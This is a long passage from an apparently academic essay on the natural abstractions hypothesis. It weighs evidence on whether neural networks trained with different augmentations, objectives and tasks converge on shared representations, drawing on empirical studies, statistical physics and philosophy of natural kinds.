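In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 pretrained vision models on 23 image datasets to test whether models that are relatively similar on one dataset are also relatively similar on another. For each pair of datasets, they calculated the correlation between the models' CKA similarity scores. The average correlation was 0.756, so the pattern of similarity usually carried over, but not always. Medical images and photographs of aircraft often produced different patterns from the rest.

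The training objective affected this consistency more than architecture or size did. Self-supervised models had the most stable relationships, and image classifiers had the least stable. Models trained on images and text were the most similar to each other, whatever their architecture. This fits the idea that shared supervision increases agreement, which the Umwelt hypothesis would also predict.

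However, Ciernik and colleagues could not completely separate the effect of the objective from that of the data, because only the image-text models had trained on the largest collections and every model trained on the ImageNet-21k collection was a classifier. The self-supervised group also included both models that match different views of an image and models that reconstruct its hidden parts. The study did not vary augmentation, so its result supports a role for design in general but provides little evidence about the pairing rule.

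A theoretical result from Shi and colleagues bears more directly on the pairing rule, because it compares two learners trained on pairs that follow the same rule. In a simplified world with a finite number of inputs, one learner minimises InfoNCE and the other minimises the spectral loss from the four-image example. Under certain conditions, and with enough data, both put all the distances between inputs in the same order. They therefore find the same nearest neighbours, but their distances differ in size and their CKA stays below 1.

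In simulations of this world, the learners needed a lot of data to agree. With about 270 million training examples, they agreed on the order of the distances between eight inputs in none of 96 comparisons. With about 17 billion, they agreed in 94. The behaviour of real networks contradicted several of the theory's predictions that Shi and colleagues tested. But the theory does show that shared pairs could be enough to make two contrastive networks agree on neighbours, even if their losses differ.

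In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead varied the earlier training and held a later objective fixed. They froze image networks trained by different methods, including DINOv2, SigLIP (which learns from images and text) and a masked autoencoder. For each one, they trained a new network, the predictor, to predict from the frozen network's output what would happen next in a simulated task, such as pushing an object. The predictors had the same architecture and learned in the same environments.

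Predictors that received their input from the masked autoencoder or SigLIP grew more similar to the DINOv2 predictor during training in most of the tasks. Similarity usually fell when the predictor first processed the image networks' output and often rose again later, so it was not simply left over from those networks. Learners can therefore become more similar even when their inputs come from networks with different view schemes. The predictors still shared an objective and an environment, and either could have caused the convergence.

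The predictor that used a ResNet, an older type of image network, remained different from the others. Li and colleagues attribute this to architecture, since the other image networks were all transformers. But the ResNet predictor also performed worse than the others on most tasks, so it may have received less useful information.

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers an explanation in which design affects a network's representations but does not create the concepts that networks share. It models a representation as a combination of a few attributes, such as "furry" or "red", plus noise. The attributes belong to the input, while the architecture and training determine how strongly the network records each one. The two networks in the four-image world fit this explanation, because both record shape and hue but in different proportions.

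To test the idea, the researchers used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a short list of active features. These features often matched better between image and text models than the original representations did. Language models' representations also matched those of text-embedding models better for common words than for rare ones, as expected if more data reduces noise. These results support the claim that models share attributes, though people's choices of what to photograph and describe may have influenced which ones.

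### Experiments that change the augmentation

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith came close to directly testing the pairing rule in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020). They tested networks on images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Networks trained on ordinary photographs tended to answer "elephant", while people tend to answer "cat".

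Changing the augmentation had a much larger effect than changing the architecture or the self-supervised objective. Aggressive random crops made networks rely more on texture, probably because a small crop often removes an object's outline but leaves its surface visible. Less aggressive crops, combined with colour distortion, noise and blur, produced networks that classified images by shape most of the time. This is good evidence that an augmentation can change which of two available properties a network relies on more.

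It is weaker evidence that augmentation decides which properties the network represents at all. Hermann and colleagues could often decode shape from the internal representations of networks that classified images by texture, so a change in preference need not remove the less favoured property. Many of their networks learned from labels, so augmentation did not always define positive pairs.

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) made a more systematic comparison in *ReSi*, a benchmark for similarity scores. They trained groups of five classifiers, changing the amount of augmentation between groups and only the random seed within each group. They then compared the models on unaugmented images. Under a good similarity score, models in the same group should be more alike than models in different groups.

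This design separates the effect of augmentation from the effect of random starting values, which comparisons of ready-made networks rarely do. But Klabunde and colleagues use it to test the scores. They assume that different amounts of augmentation produce different representations, so if a score fails to separate the groups, they count that against the score, not the assumption. The test also varies the amount of augmentation in supervised training, rather than comparing self-supervised learners whose pairs preserve different properties.

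In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (2024), Moutakanni and colleagues asked whether self-supervised learners need hand-made distortions. They retrained DINOv2 with much less augmentation, keeping only cropping and the hiding of image patches in the simplest version. Removing the distortions clearly reduced performance with a small training set, but only slightly with a very large one.

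Moutakanni and colleagues also applied the same colour distortion to both views of a photograph. The distorted colours then remained useful for matching the views, so training did not push the network to ignore colour. Performance stayed close to that of the original method. They infer that the distortions help mainly by adding variety to the training data, and less by making the network disregard certain features.

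This is a problem for any version of the argument in which colour distortion is essential to finding useful abstractions. It does not show that the networks learned the same representation with and without distortion, because two networks could recognise dogs equally well while only one retained the colour of the dogs' coats. The networks were also still trained with cropping, which trains a network to treat different parts of one photograph alike. The 2026 comparisons by Gröger, Shi and their colleagues are also relevant because they include masked autoencoders, which do not match views, but those models differ from the others in more than augmentation.

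Networks that score as similar on ordinary photographs may still treat other inputs differently. Feather and colleagues (2023) examined this in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an artificial input that produces nearly the same internal response in a network as a natural input. To make one, the researchers started with noise and adjusted it until the network's response at a chosen layer matched its response to a natural input, such as a photograph of a dog.

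Metamers from late layers were often unrecognisable to people, and frequently to other networks. Each network therefore ignored some differences that the others did not, including differences it did not need to ignore for its task. The study covered both supervised and self-supervised networks, and its results count against the idea that a common task or training recipe fully determines which inputs a network treats as the same. They also show a limit of CKA and nearest-neighbour scores, which compare networks only on the inputs a researcher chooses.

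### The comparison that would separate the explanations

None of these studies varies only the view scheme and then measures how far self-supervised networks agree. A suitable experiment would use the same architecture, loss and number of outputs for every network. One group might learn from crops with colour distortion, another from crops that preserve colour, and another from neighbouring video frames with no distortion. Every group's images would need to come from the same video footage, so that only the view scheme differed.

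Each group would need several networks with different random seeds, so that researchers could compare the similarity of networks within a group to the similarity of networks in different groups. If the gap were close to zero, the scheme would make little difference to the relations that the score captures. The argument from shared design predicts a large gap, with similarity between groups no better than chance. Researchers would also need to calibrate the scores and use more than one, since two of the networks in the four-image world have a CKA of 0.83 but no nearest neighbours in common.

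The existing evidence favours the weak conclusion for networks with similar recipes. Networks trained with different losses can learn the same neighbours when given identical pairs, and even untrained networks can look alike, so agreement among similar networks adds little support for natural abstractions. The weak conclusion is harder to defend for vision and language models, which share more neighbours than chance predicts despite having no common pairing rule. Their agreement is stronger evidence, but it should raise the odds by less than the eightfold increase in the invented case of learners with quite different schemes, because human photographs and captions connect the two kinds of model.

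The evidence leans against the strong conclusion. Augmentation can make a network rely more on shape than texture, but in the clearest experiment on this, shape often remained readable in networks that relied more on texture. Networks can also learn useful representations at scale without most hand-made distortions. To support the strong conclusion, researchers would have to show that an abstraction shared by many networks becomes unreadable under other reasonable view schemes, and that those networks learn something equally useful in its place.

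## The reply that the world's regularities decide which abstractions can be learned

An engineer who recolours photographs of a dog decides that colour will be of little use for matching them, but the dog's outline stays the same for reasons outside the engineer's control. The outline falls where the dog's body meets the lawn behind it, and changing the colour of the light doesn't move that boundary. A network can learn shape from recoloured pairs only because objects and light behave this way. Defenders of the natural abstractions hypothesis can argue more generally that a pairing rule works only if something stays the same between the views, and that people select from the things that stay the same without inventing them.

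### Selection and invention

The natural latents theorem makes part of the reply precise. Suppose that a program makes two views by cropping and recolouring one photograph, $\bar{x}$, and draws the random settings separately for each view. For someone who has the photograph, one view gives no further information about the other, so the photograph mediates between them. By the theorem, anything that a learner could work out with certainty from either view alone must therefore be a function of the photograph:

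$$
\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2) \implies \Lambda = h(\bar{x})
$$

The separate random settings are essential, because distorting each view separately cannot give the two views anything in common that the original photograph lacked. Suppose the program also stamps the same random number, from 1 to 256, in the corner of both views. The views now share eight bits of information that have nothing to do with dogs, and a network could match them by reading the number. In this case the engineer has invented a latent. Moutakanni and colleagues also gave the views something new in common when they applied one random colour distortion to both.

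Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, distinguish between things that depend on minds for their existence and things whose properties depend on how people think about them. Human beings could not exist without human minds, since they have them, but their properties don't depend on anyone's theory about them. Similarly, when an engineer recolours a photograph of a brown dog to make it blue, the blue copy depends on the engineer for its existence, but the dog's outline has the same shape whatever the engineer believes.

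This is a serious problem for the strong conclusion. Driving on the left is a convention because driving on the right would work just as well if everyone did it. Shared abstractions would be conventions in this sense only if other pairing rules produced different abstractions that served the same purposes equally well. The argument from shared design doesn't include that premise, and a network that ignores colour will sort ripe fruit badly no matter how many engineers use the same recipe.

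The reply gives less support to the claim of convergence. Ten road maps of a valley may agree about every road, and the roads are real, but that is no reason to expect a geologist mapping the rock underneath to draw the same map. Similarly, ten networks may all have learned the same real property of dogs because ten engineers selected it. A defender of convergence has to show that learners would learn much the same properties even if their designers had different aims.

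### Stability across view schemes

A second version of the reply tries to meet this demand by calling an abstraction natural if learners recover it under many different view schemes. Let $R_s(\Lambda)$ be how accurately someone can read the latent $\Lambda$ from a learner trained with scheme $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1. Give each scheme a weight $w_s$, with the weights adding up to 1. The stability of the latent is then

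$$
N(\Lambda) = \sum_s w_s\, R_s(\Lambda)
$$

A latent has a stability of 1 if every scheme recovers it perfectly, whatever the weights. If only one scheme recovers it, its stability can be no higher than that scheme's weight. The random number in the corner of the views would have a stability near zero, because it disappears when the engineer stops stamping it there.

Air in a sealed box at equilibrium comes close to the ideal case. A cubic millimetre of air at room temperature and ordinary pressure contains about 25 million billion molecules. Estimating the temperature from the speeds of $N$ molecules gives a typical relative error of

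$$
\sqrt{\frac{2}{3N}}
$$

For a cubic millimetre, the error is less than two millionths of a degree. An engineer could pair chunks from opposite corners of the box, chunks of different sizes, or a chunk now with a chunk tomorrow, and would get the same temperature each time. The results differ noticeably only when the chunks are extremely small. For a chunk of a hundred molecules, the typical error is about 24 degrees.

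For contrast, suppose an engineer pairs two snapshots of the same chunk, taken a hundredth of a nanosecond apart. Most molecules will not have collided between the two, so the second snapshot shows nearly the same arrangement as the first. A learner with good enough sensors could match the snapshots by the positions of individual molecules. Those positions are as real as the temperature, but very few pairing rules would lead a learner to recover them. Snapshots a microsecond apart would not share them, because each molecule would have collided thousands of times.

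Even in a gas, the pairing rule can affect which quantities the learner recovers. Suppose a wall divides each of many boxes into two chambers, and temperature and pressure vary from box to box. If the wall slides freely but blocks heat, the two chambers reach the same pressure but may differ in temperature. If the wall is fixed but conducts heat, they reach the same temperature but may differ in pressure.

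| How the engineer pairs chunks of gas | What both chunks reveal |
|---|---|
| Both from one chamber | Temperature and pressure |
| From either side of a sliding wall that blocks heat | Pressure |
| From either side of a fixed wall that conducts heat | Temperature |

The engineer chooses a row of this table, but the physics of the gas and the wall determines what the row contains. The table also fits Chan, Lang and Jenner's requirement that the common set of abstractions be roughly discrete, because moving from one row to another adds or removes a whole quantity rather than producing slightly different blends of temperature and pressure.

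A similar choice arises with everyday objects. Someone who knows the shape of a rigid wooden chair can tell from any one leg where the rest of the chair is and which way it faces. Pairing different parts of the chair at one moment therefore recovers its position and orientation, whereas pairing the whole chair with itself at different times, as people move it around a room, recovers its shape.

Pairing observations by time or space avoids invented copies, but the engineer still chooses the gap, the sensor and what to record. In a film of a car park, frames a minute apart share the parked cars, while frames a month apart share only the painted bays and the buildings. An ordinary camera records each car's colour, while a thermal camera records which engines are still warm. Somebody also chose to film a car park, so a network trained on the film will learn little about rivers. But the engineer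 did not decide how long people leave their cars or how fast an engine cools.

### An observer who cares about one molecule

The gas is a favourable example partly because people usually care about its large-scale behaviour. A critic may doubt that pressure is a natural abstraction for an observer who cares only about where one particular molecule will be a second from now. On this view, pressure seems natural to people only because they are large objects with goals that involve other large objects.

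A defender can answer that the observer has nothing better to track. Predicting the molecule's path would require measuring it and its neighbours with extreme precision, since each collision multiplies a small error in a molecule's direction by roughly a hundred. Ten collisions, which take between one and two nanoseconds in ordinary air, multiply the error by about $10^{20}$. After a second, the gas's pressure, temperature and volume summarise everything the observer can still infer from the earlier measurements about the state of the gas, including the position of that one molecule.

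The critic can object that this summary does not help an observer who wants to know where the molecule is. Sorting the possible states of the gas by pressure is almost unrelated to sorting them by the molecule's location, so learning the pressure would tell the observer almost nothing about the location. That is true, but the observer cannot solve the problem by choosing to track location instead, because no available measurement would predict it. The observer can only choose to discard more of the summary. An observer who wanted a very fine detail of the molecule's position, such as its tenth digit, could discard the whole summary and guess just as well.

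The defender and the critic can agree that an abstraction depends on what an observer can measure. For the gas, this dependence is very weak, since making the sensors a million times as precise would extend the forecast by about three collisions, or less than half a nanosecond. The dependence is much stronger for the colour of a dog seen through a black-and-white camera, although a generally intelligent system might find ways around the limits of its sensors.

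A pairing rule can act like a weak sensor, but the limit it imposes is an engineer's choice. An engineer who distorts colour limits one network and could stop doing so, whereas chaos limits every observer of the gas whose measurements have finite precision. The gas therefore supports the claim that some abstractions survive almost any realistic change of observer, but it doesn't show that an image network's abstractions are among them.

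One way to deal with the remaining dependence on sensors is to average over observers, and perhaps over their goals. A property would then be natural if it were a good summary for most observers. This is the stability score with observers in place of view schemes, and it makes naturalness a matter of degree. If different observers need very different summaries, the average will still exist, but we won't be able to infer much from it about the concepts of a particular mind.

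### Coarse-graining as a choice

Some critics argue that even the gas depends on choices that physics doesn't settle. To describe it with a few numbers, a physicist has to coarse-grain, or treat many different arrangements of molecules as the same. The critics point to entropy, which in Ludwig Boltzmann's approach depends on the number of arrangements, $W$, that match a large-scale description:

$$
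S = k \ln W
$$

Here $k$ is a constant. In classical physics, positions and speeds vary continuously, so the number of arrangements is infinite. Physicists make it finite by dividing the possibilities into small cells and counting the cells. The value of the entropy therefore depends on the cell size they choose. Josiah Willard Gibbs's definition uses exact probabilities and needs no cells, but on that definition the entropy of an isolated gas never increases unless someone coarse-grains the probabilities.

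This objection is much weaker for temperature than for entropy. If a physicist splits every cell into $m$ smaller ones, $W$ becomes $mW$ and the entropy rises by $k \ln m$ for every energy the gas might have. Temperature depends on how quickly entropy changes with energy $E$ when the volume and number of molecules stay fixed:

$$
\frac{1}{T} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial E}
$$

Adding the same constant at every energy does not change this slope, so the temperature stays the same. In this respect, temperature is a good example of an abstraction that does not depend on the observer's choices.

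The choice of which differences to ignore has more serious consequences. Suppose the box contains two isotopes of neon, which differ in mass but behave almost identically in chemical reactions. An observer who cannot tell them apart will describe the neon as one gas. Another observer with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by mass, can also measure the proportion of each isotope. If the gas is well mixed, the proportion is the same in any chunk. This proportion is an additional abstraction and does not replace temperature, so the two observers have learned different subsets of a common set.

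Critics also point out that temperature has no single microscopic basis. In an ordinary gas, it reflects the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but a box of pure radiation has a temperature and no molecules. They infer that temperature is a convenient summary and not one of nature's own divisions. This is a good objection to identifying temperature with one microscopic property, but a weaker objection to its stability across schemes. A gas and radiation in contact will settle at the same temperature, so pairing the two would recover temperature. Its appearance in such different systems therefore makes it more stable.

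### Human instruments and human scales

A harder objection for trained networks is that the instruments behind their data are human-centric too, not just the photographs that Bosch and colleagues discuss. Ordinary cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, at speeds that suit human vision, and microphones cover the range of human hearing. Adding satellite images, medical scans and protein structures would broaden the data, but people would still have designed the instruments, chosen the resolution and decided what to measure.

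Physics suggests that scale matters here. Treating light as rays works well for designing spectacles. Where a curved surface focuses light into a bright line, as on the bottom of a swimming pool, the ray description predicts infinite brightness. The wave description predicts finite brightness, with fine fringes around the line. A concept such as "ray" can therefore be stable across many ways of observing the world at one scale and fail at another. Studying networks trained on everyday photographs would not reveal the failure.

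This narrows the hypothesis more than it refutes it. Human instruments are also more varied than human senses. If a network could recover an object's shape from X-rays, sonar or touch, the narrow range of visible light would no longer be a good explanation of why it found shape.

Fiction is a harder case for anyone who relies on agreement alone. Language models trained on separate collections of novels could form very similar concepts of an orc, and many ways of pairing passages would recover it. Scholz and Vosgerau use orcs and wizards to criticise a theory on which natural concepts are those that a mind can store and use efficiently. They argue that the theory would probably count an orc as natural, although nobody can learn about orcs by investigating the physical world. Stability across pairing rules has the same weakness if every rule draws on human writing. A learner that forms the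 concept of an orc has picked up a stable feature of novels, but one that novelists invented.

### Which schemes to count

The stability score also requires someone to decide which schemes to include. Including every possible scheme does not help. In the world of red and blue cubes and balls, there are three ways to sort the images into two equal groups: by shape, by hue, or by putting the red cube with the blue ball. Each grouping has a pairing rule that preserves it and changes the other two. Each therefore has an average stability of one-third when the three rules are weighted equally, so the score cannot distinguish shape from the odd third grouping.

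Restricting the set solves this problem but makes the result depend on the restriction. The computer-generated scenes that von Kügelgen and colleagues used are an example. Two of the six ways of making views reported earlier used only crops, and the other four altered colour. The table below gives the average R² values for two of the latents.

| Schemes included | Object position | Background hue |
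|---|---|---|
| All six, weighted equally | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| The four that alter colour | 0.62 | 0.01 |
| The two that only crop | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Both families, weighted equally | 0.33 | 0.51 |

When all six schemes are weighted equally, the object's position looks more natural than the background's hue. Giving the two families equal weight reverses the order, even though the networks and measurements are the same. The researchers didn't intend these schemes to be a fair sample of all reasonable ones. But any such average depends on a set of schemes and their weights, and if engineers choose both, the average is open to the same charge of designer-relativity.

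A defender could let the world determine the set by counting only pairs that are close in time or space. In the film of the four objects, this was enough to rank shape above hue at every useful gap. The defender would still have to decide how to weight short gaps against long ones. That choice could matter a great deal when one property lasts longer in time and another extends further in space, though it matters little when one property outlasts the other everywhere.

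### Clusters of properties

Philosophers face a similar problem in deciding which categories are natural kinds. Gold and tigers are standard candidates, unlike "things within three miles of the Eiffel Tower". The dispute is partly about whether the world alone determines which categories are natural or whether human interests also help determine this, and the different answers support different versions of the natural abstractions hypothesis.

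Richard Boyd's account treats many natural kinds as homeostatic property clusters, which are groups of properties that causal processes tend to keep together. Dogs share a body plan, a way of moving and a range of sounds because they inherit them from common ancestors. No single property is required, so a dog with three legs is still a dog. As Scholz and Vosgerau explain, the account allows kinds to have a history and vague boundaries while treating the patterns as objective.

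Clusters matter for view schemes because learners can find the same kind through different properties. Suppose there are two equally common kinds of animal and ten properties, each of which points to the correct kind 80 per cent of the time and varies independently of the others within each kind. One learner's view scheme preserves five of the properties, and another's preserves the other five. If each learner goes by the majority of its properties, it identifies the kind correctly about 94 per cent of the time. The two learners therefore agree on about 89 per cent of animals, although they use none of the same properties.

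In the four-image world, by contrast, a learner that sorts by shape and one that sorts by hue agree only half the time. That world shows how much a view scheme can matter when properties do not cluster, but it exaggerates the effect for things like dogs, whose properties do cluster. Recovering the dog cluster under one scheme therefore gives some reason to expect it under others, provided that each scheme leaves enough of the properties intact.

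Boyd's clusters would support a fairly strong version of the hypothesis, in which learners with different sensors and pairing rules converge on the same kinds wherever the world has tight clusters. The hypothesis would be weaker for properties outside any cluster, such as the tint of a lawn. Boyd's later work gave more weight to human inquiry. According to Scholz and Vosgerau, he came to treat naturalness as relative to "disciplinary matrices", roughly the aims and concepts of a field of study, and accepted several legitimate ways of dividing up nature. We would then expect learners to converge within a field, but not necessarily between fields.

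### Many real classifications

The philosopher of biology John Dupré goes further with a view he calls promiscuous realism. In a passage that Wilson quotes, Dupré denies that there is any "God-given, unique way to classify" the products of evolution. The best classification depends on its purpose as well as on the organisms. An ecologist may group animals into predators and prey, while an evolutionary biologist groups them by descent, and neither is mistaken. In *Promiscuous Realism*, Dupré (1996) accepts that evolution, ecology and physical form are connected but sees no good reason to expect them to produce the same groups.

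Promiscuous realism fits the first version of the reply well. People choose among real divisions, so their interests explain which ones they use without making those divisions fictional. But promiscuous realism gives little support to convergence. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some philosophers think there may be more natural kinds than human categories can capture, so different communities could pick out different ones.

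A very large number of real kinds also weakens the version of the hypothesis in which learners take different subsets of one common set. Suppose two learners each pick 1,000 abstractions at random. They will share about 500 if the common set has 2,000 members, but only one on average if it has a million. A human learner might then recognize almost none of the other's concepts, even though all of them are real. Actual learners don't pick at random, so the important question is whether something about the world leads them to the same part of the set.

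### Kinds that constrain an inquiry

*Scurvy and the Ontology of Natural Kinds* (Magnus, 2023) defines a natural kind as a category that inquirers need in order to succeed in a particular domain. People choose the domain, but the world determines which categories work there. Vitamin C is a clear example of a kind that depends on a domain. Most animals that need it make their own, whereas humans, guinea pigs and a few others have to eat it. It is an important kind in the study of nutrition but irrelevant to astrophysics. Still, nutritionists did not invent it, and sailors who lacked it would have developed scurvy whatever anyone believed.

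The history of scurvy is also a test of stability. In 1747 James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sailors, two to each treatment, and the two given oranges and lemons did best. The British navy began issuing lemon juice in 1795. In 1860 it switched to West Indian limes, which contained much less vitamin C, and its methods of preparing and storing the juice removed most of that. Few people noticed the loss, because ships had become fast enough to carry fresh food. Polar expeditions in the early twentieth century could not restock so easily and suffered badly from scurvy.

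"Citrus prevents scurvy" was a reliable rule while the fruit came from the Mediterranean, but it failed when the supply changed. The category that held up was vitamin C, the nutrient Albert Szent-Györgyi isolated in 1928. Magnus concludes that practical success can depend on a category too superficial to be relied on. Similarly, an abstraction shared by every network trained with one recipe could be as superficial as "citrus", which is a reason to vary the training conditions even when the abstraction has worked well so far.

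This account supports a conditional version of the natural abstractions hypothesis, in which learners who succeed in the same domain will need the same abstractions. It doesn't imply that learners in different domains will share them. The abstractions learners need also depend heavily on how much the domain demands, since Lind could help his patients without knowing what had cured them.

### Kinds that serve many inquirers

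Franklin-Hall's *Natural Kinds as Categorical Bottlenecks* gives the account closest to averaging over observers. She begins with a problem for the view that natural kinds are entirely independent of people. Scientists' categories depend partly on what they want to explain. Early chemists, for example, might have classified elements partly by atomic weight if they had cared more about the speed of reactions. It would be remarkable luck if categories shaped by people's interests matched divisions that had nothing to do with those interests.

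Her argument resembles the argument from shared design, with scientific priorities in place of view schemes, but she does not conclude that natural kinds are arbitrary. She proposes that they are categorical bottlenecks, which are categories that serve actual inquirers well and also serve most "neighboring agents", whose aims and abilities differ somewhat from theirs. If natural kinds were simply whatever categories served people's purposes, then people who cared only about picking out three ceiling fans and a geranium would make that group a natural kind.

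Whether bottlenecks exist depends on the world. One source is the clustering of properties, which leads inquirers with different interests to the same groups. Another is what Franklin-Hall calls the universe's multi-use architecture. Neurons, for example, contribute to many abilities in animals as different as snails and seals, so scientists trying to explain very different behaviours would still need the category "neuron". Some kinds are useful for far more purposes than others, which is a reason to expect that learners would not choose at random from a large stock of real kinds.

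Bottlenecks also have limits. Franklin-Hall notes that patterns of tooth wear can depend on where an animal lives, so an animal's teeth may be worn more like those of nearby animals of another species than those of distant members of its own. Inquirers who cared only about tooth wear would do better with categories other than species. On her account, species can still be natural kinds if they serve most of the neighbouring inquirers.

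She also says that people decide which inquirers count, since they determine both what makes one inquirer close to another and how close a neighbour has to be. She therefore classes her account as anti-realist. Magnus points out that she would also class his account and Boyd's as anti-realist, although both men call themselves realists. For the natural abstractions hypothesis, the range of minds that each account covers matters more than whether the account is called realist.

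Franklin-Hall's account would support a version of the hypothesis in which minds fairly similar to ours share many of our abstractions, though the support weakens as the minds become less like ours. This version is a substantive claim, because it would be false in a world without clusters or multi-use kinds. But it would establish the original claim about a "wide variety" of cognitive systems only if a wide range of minds turned out to be similar enough to ours.

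Researchers could study that range for networks without first agreeing on a threshold. They could start from a standard recipe of crops and colour distortion, vary it in several directions, and record how far they can go before each abstraction is lost. Temperature in a box of air would survive nearly every change of pairing rule, while the hue of a background would disappear with the first strong colour distortion. Shape, "dog" and "person" presumably fall between the two, and researchers would learn more about the hypothesis from their positions than from a single verdict on whether they are natural.

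## The reply that demanding tasks force the same abstractions

An engineer who trains a fruit-sorting network with strong colour distortion will soon find that it confuses ripe fruit with unripe. The engineer can then change the augmentation, or train the network further on sorted fruit until it learns to use colour. Defenders of the natural abstractions hypothesis can argue more generally that the view scheme may affect what a learner picks up first, but only a few sets of concepts will work for a learner that must succeed at a wide range of tasks. Learners that started with different schemes should therefore end up with similar concepts.

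Tasks can put this pressure on the learner, when training rewards success at them. They can also put it on the designer, who tries several augmentations and keeps the ones that score well. Pressure on learners could make networks agree even when their pairing rules differ, while pressure on designers would explain why so many of them use the same rule.

### Cheap abstractions and open-ended goals

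Defenders accept that a mind could, in principle, do without natural abstractions. It could predict a cat's movements by simulating every particle in the cat. But the computation could grow exponentially with the number of particles, and a system learning without useful categories might need exponentially many examples. Tracking the cat's position and direction takes far less computation and data, so defenders expect nearly all highly capable systems to do something like it.

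Efficiency explains why a system that has to predict the cat would track the cat, but not why systems with different goals would need the same concepts. To explain that, defenders of the hypothesis appeal to goals that reward general ability. In some games, players don't learn how to win until late. Until then, it makes sense to gather resources, information and all-purpose tools, which help with most ways of winning. An agent in that position has a reason to track many features of its surroundings and to learn new ones quickly once its goal becomes clear. People seem able to learn unfamiliar concepts quickly. Most have no use for the dance that tells honeybees where to find nectar, but they can understand it from a short description.

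Critics reply that biologists needed years of study to decode the dance, and did so because they wanted to understand bees. Calling this convergence is misleading, because one mind had to set out to learn the other's concepts. This is a good objection to the claim that different systems will use the same abstractions, but a weaker one to the claim that they can learn each other's. That ability might be enough for a researcher who wants to understand an AI. However, a trained image network that no longer learns cannot acquire new abstractions, so if its training removed all colour information, describing ripe fruit to it will not restore that information.

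Agents that are too weak or too specialised to learn everything may still use different subsets of the common set. Defenders expect more overlap between agents with similar sensors and goals. The hypothesis allows two agents to share no abstractions, but it remains testable because the set is discrete.

### A game on thirty-six pixels

The grid game that critics use to show the effect of goals is a case of this kind. The board has six rows of six pixels, each black or white. A player moves a cursor one pixel at a time and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps, the player gets a point for every pixel of the right colour. Ann wants the top half black and the bottom half white. Ben, who plays on his own board, wants the inner four-by-four square black and the rim white.

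Either player could memorise what to do at each pixel, which would take 72 rules, one for each combination of position and colour. A player who divides the board into two regions needs only four rules, plus the definitions of the regions. If memory is scarce, Ann and Ben will both use an abstraction, as the argument from limited memory predicts. But Ann will divide the board into top and bottom halves, while Ben will divide it into the inner square and the rim.

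These two divisions are independent. The inner square contains 16 of the 36 pixels, and 8 of the 18 pixels in the top half, which is the same proportion:

$$
P(\text{inner} \mid \text{top}) = \frac{8}{18} = \frac{16}{36} = P(\text{inner})
$$

Knowing whether a pixel is in the top half therefore gives 0 bits of information about whether it is in the inner square. Ann's abstraction is also useless for Ben's goal, because a board that is perfect for Ann would earn 18 out of 36 points under Ben's rules, the average score of a random board.

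More practice at the same goals would not lead the players to the same abstractions. But a player who might receive either goal, and learns which one only late in the game, needs both ways of dividing the board. So does a player who shares a board with an opponent. If Ann has to predict which pixels Ben will flip, the inner square becomes useful to her even though her own goal hasn't changed. Defenders of the hypothesis can fairly say that other agents' goals are part of the environment, but this point applies only to agents that affect each other.

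Adding goals has a less welcome effect too. Suppose that each new goal assigns a target colour to every pixel at random. There are 630 pairs of pixels, and any pair has an even chance of getting the same target colour. After $k$ random goals, the average number of pairs that a player can still treat alike is

$$
\frac{630}{2^k}
$$

After ten goals, this is less than one. Two players with different sets of ten random goals would then agree almost completely, but on a list of 36 separate pixels, with no abstraction left. The natural abstractions hypothesis therefore needs tasks that are varied enough to require the same distinctions but alike enough that the same details are irrelevant to all of them.

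### Fewer solutions for more tasks

Huh and colleagues argue that networks converge partly because of the tasks they have to learn. Their multitask scaling hypothesis treats each task as a constraint and holds that fewer representations will satisfy many constraints than will satisfy a few. In their view, masked autoencoders and language models already learn many tasks at once.

Let $R(T)$ be the set of representations that are good enough for a set of tasks $T$. Then

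$$
R(T_1 \cup T_2) = R(T_1) \cap R(T_2)
$$

Adding tasks can never make more representations acceptable. But two learners with different tasks have different sets of acceptable representations, so they could choose dissimilar ones even if both sets are small. Ann and Ben could both use a representation with four regions, but each has a simpler one available. Huh and colleagues accept that systems built for narrow purposes might not converge. A program that predicts protein structures may have little in common with one that keeps a car in its lane.

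A harder test of the multitask argument therefore uses learners with no task in common. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, ran such a test with the positions of 5,075 real cities. The networks received only code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the area of a triangle with cities at its corners. They never received the cities' coordinates.

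Networks that learned one task arranged the cities in very different ways. For example, the distance task produced thread-like shapes, and the compass direction task produced scattered clusters. Networks that learned two or three tasks were much more alike, even when they had no tasks in common, and their average similarity, measured by CKA, reached about 0.85 in the later layers. Chance probably doesn't explain the increase, because any inflation of CKA by chance would also have affected the networks that learned a single task.

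This is good evidence that variety in tasks can produce agreement, but Park chose tasks that all depend on the same coordinates. Park could also read the coordinates from most of the networks trained on a single task, so the extra tasks mainly made the arrangement of that information more similar across networks. Ann's and Ben's goals also depend on position, but each requires only about one bit of information about it, and the bits differ. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) argues for a similar condition, that varied tasks can lead to a shared representation as long as together they span the underlying representation of the data.

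Park's later experiments give less support to the idea that a broadly trained system can pick up whatever it needs. Park trained one network on all seven tasks, added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, and then trained the network further on one task at a time. After training on angles, the network could also use the new cities fairly well in other tasks, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. When Park combined tasks in this later training, some tasks made the network worse at fitting the new cities into its existing map. These networks were small and far from the general intelligence that defenders have in mind, but the experiments show that learning many tasks does not guarantee this flexibility.

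### What success across many goals implies

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a more exact result about agents that can achieve many goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the current state in full, and the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent must be able to achieve goals made of up to $n$ smaller goals, and its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Someone who knows only how the agent acts can then calculate an estimate $\hat{P}$ of each probability, with an error of at most

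$$
\left|\hat{P} - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}
$$

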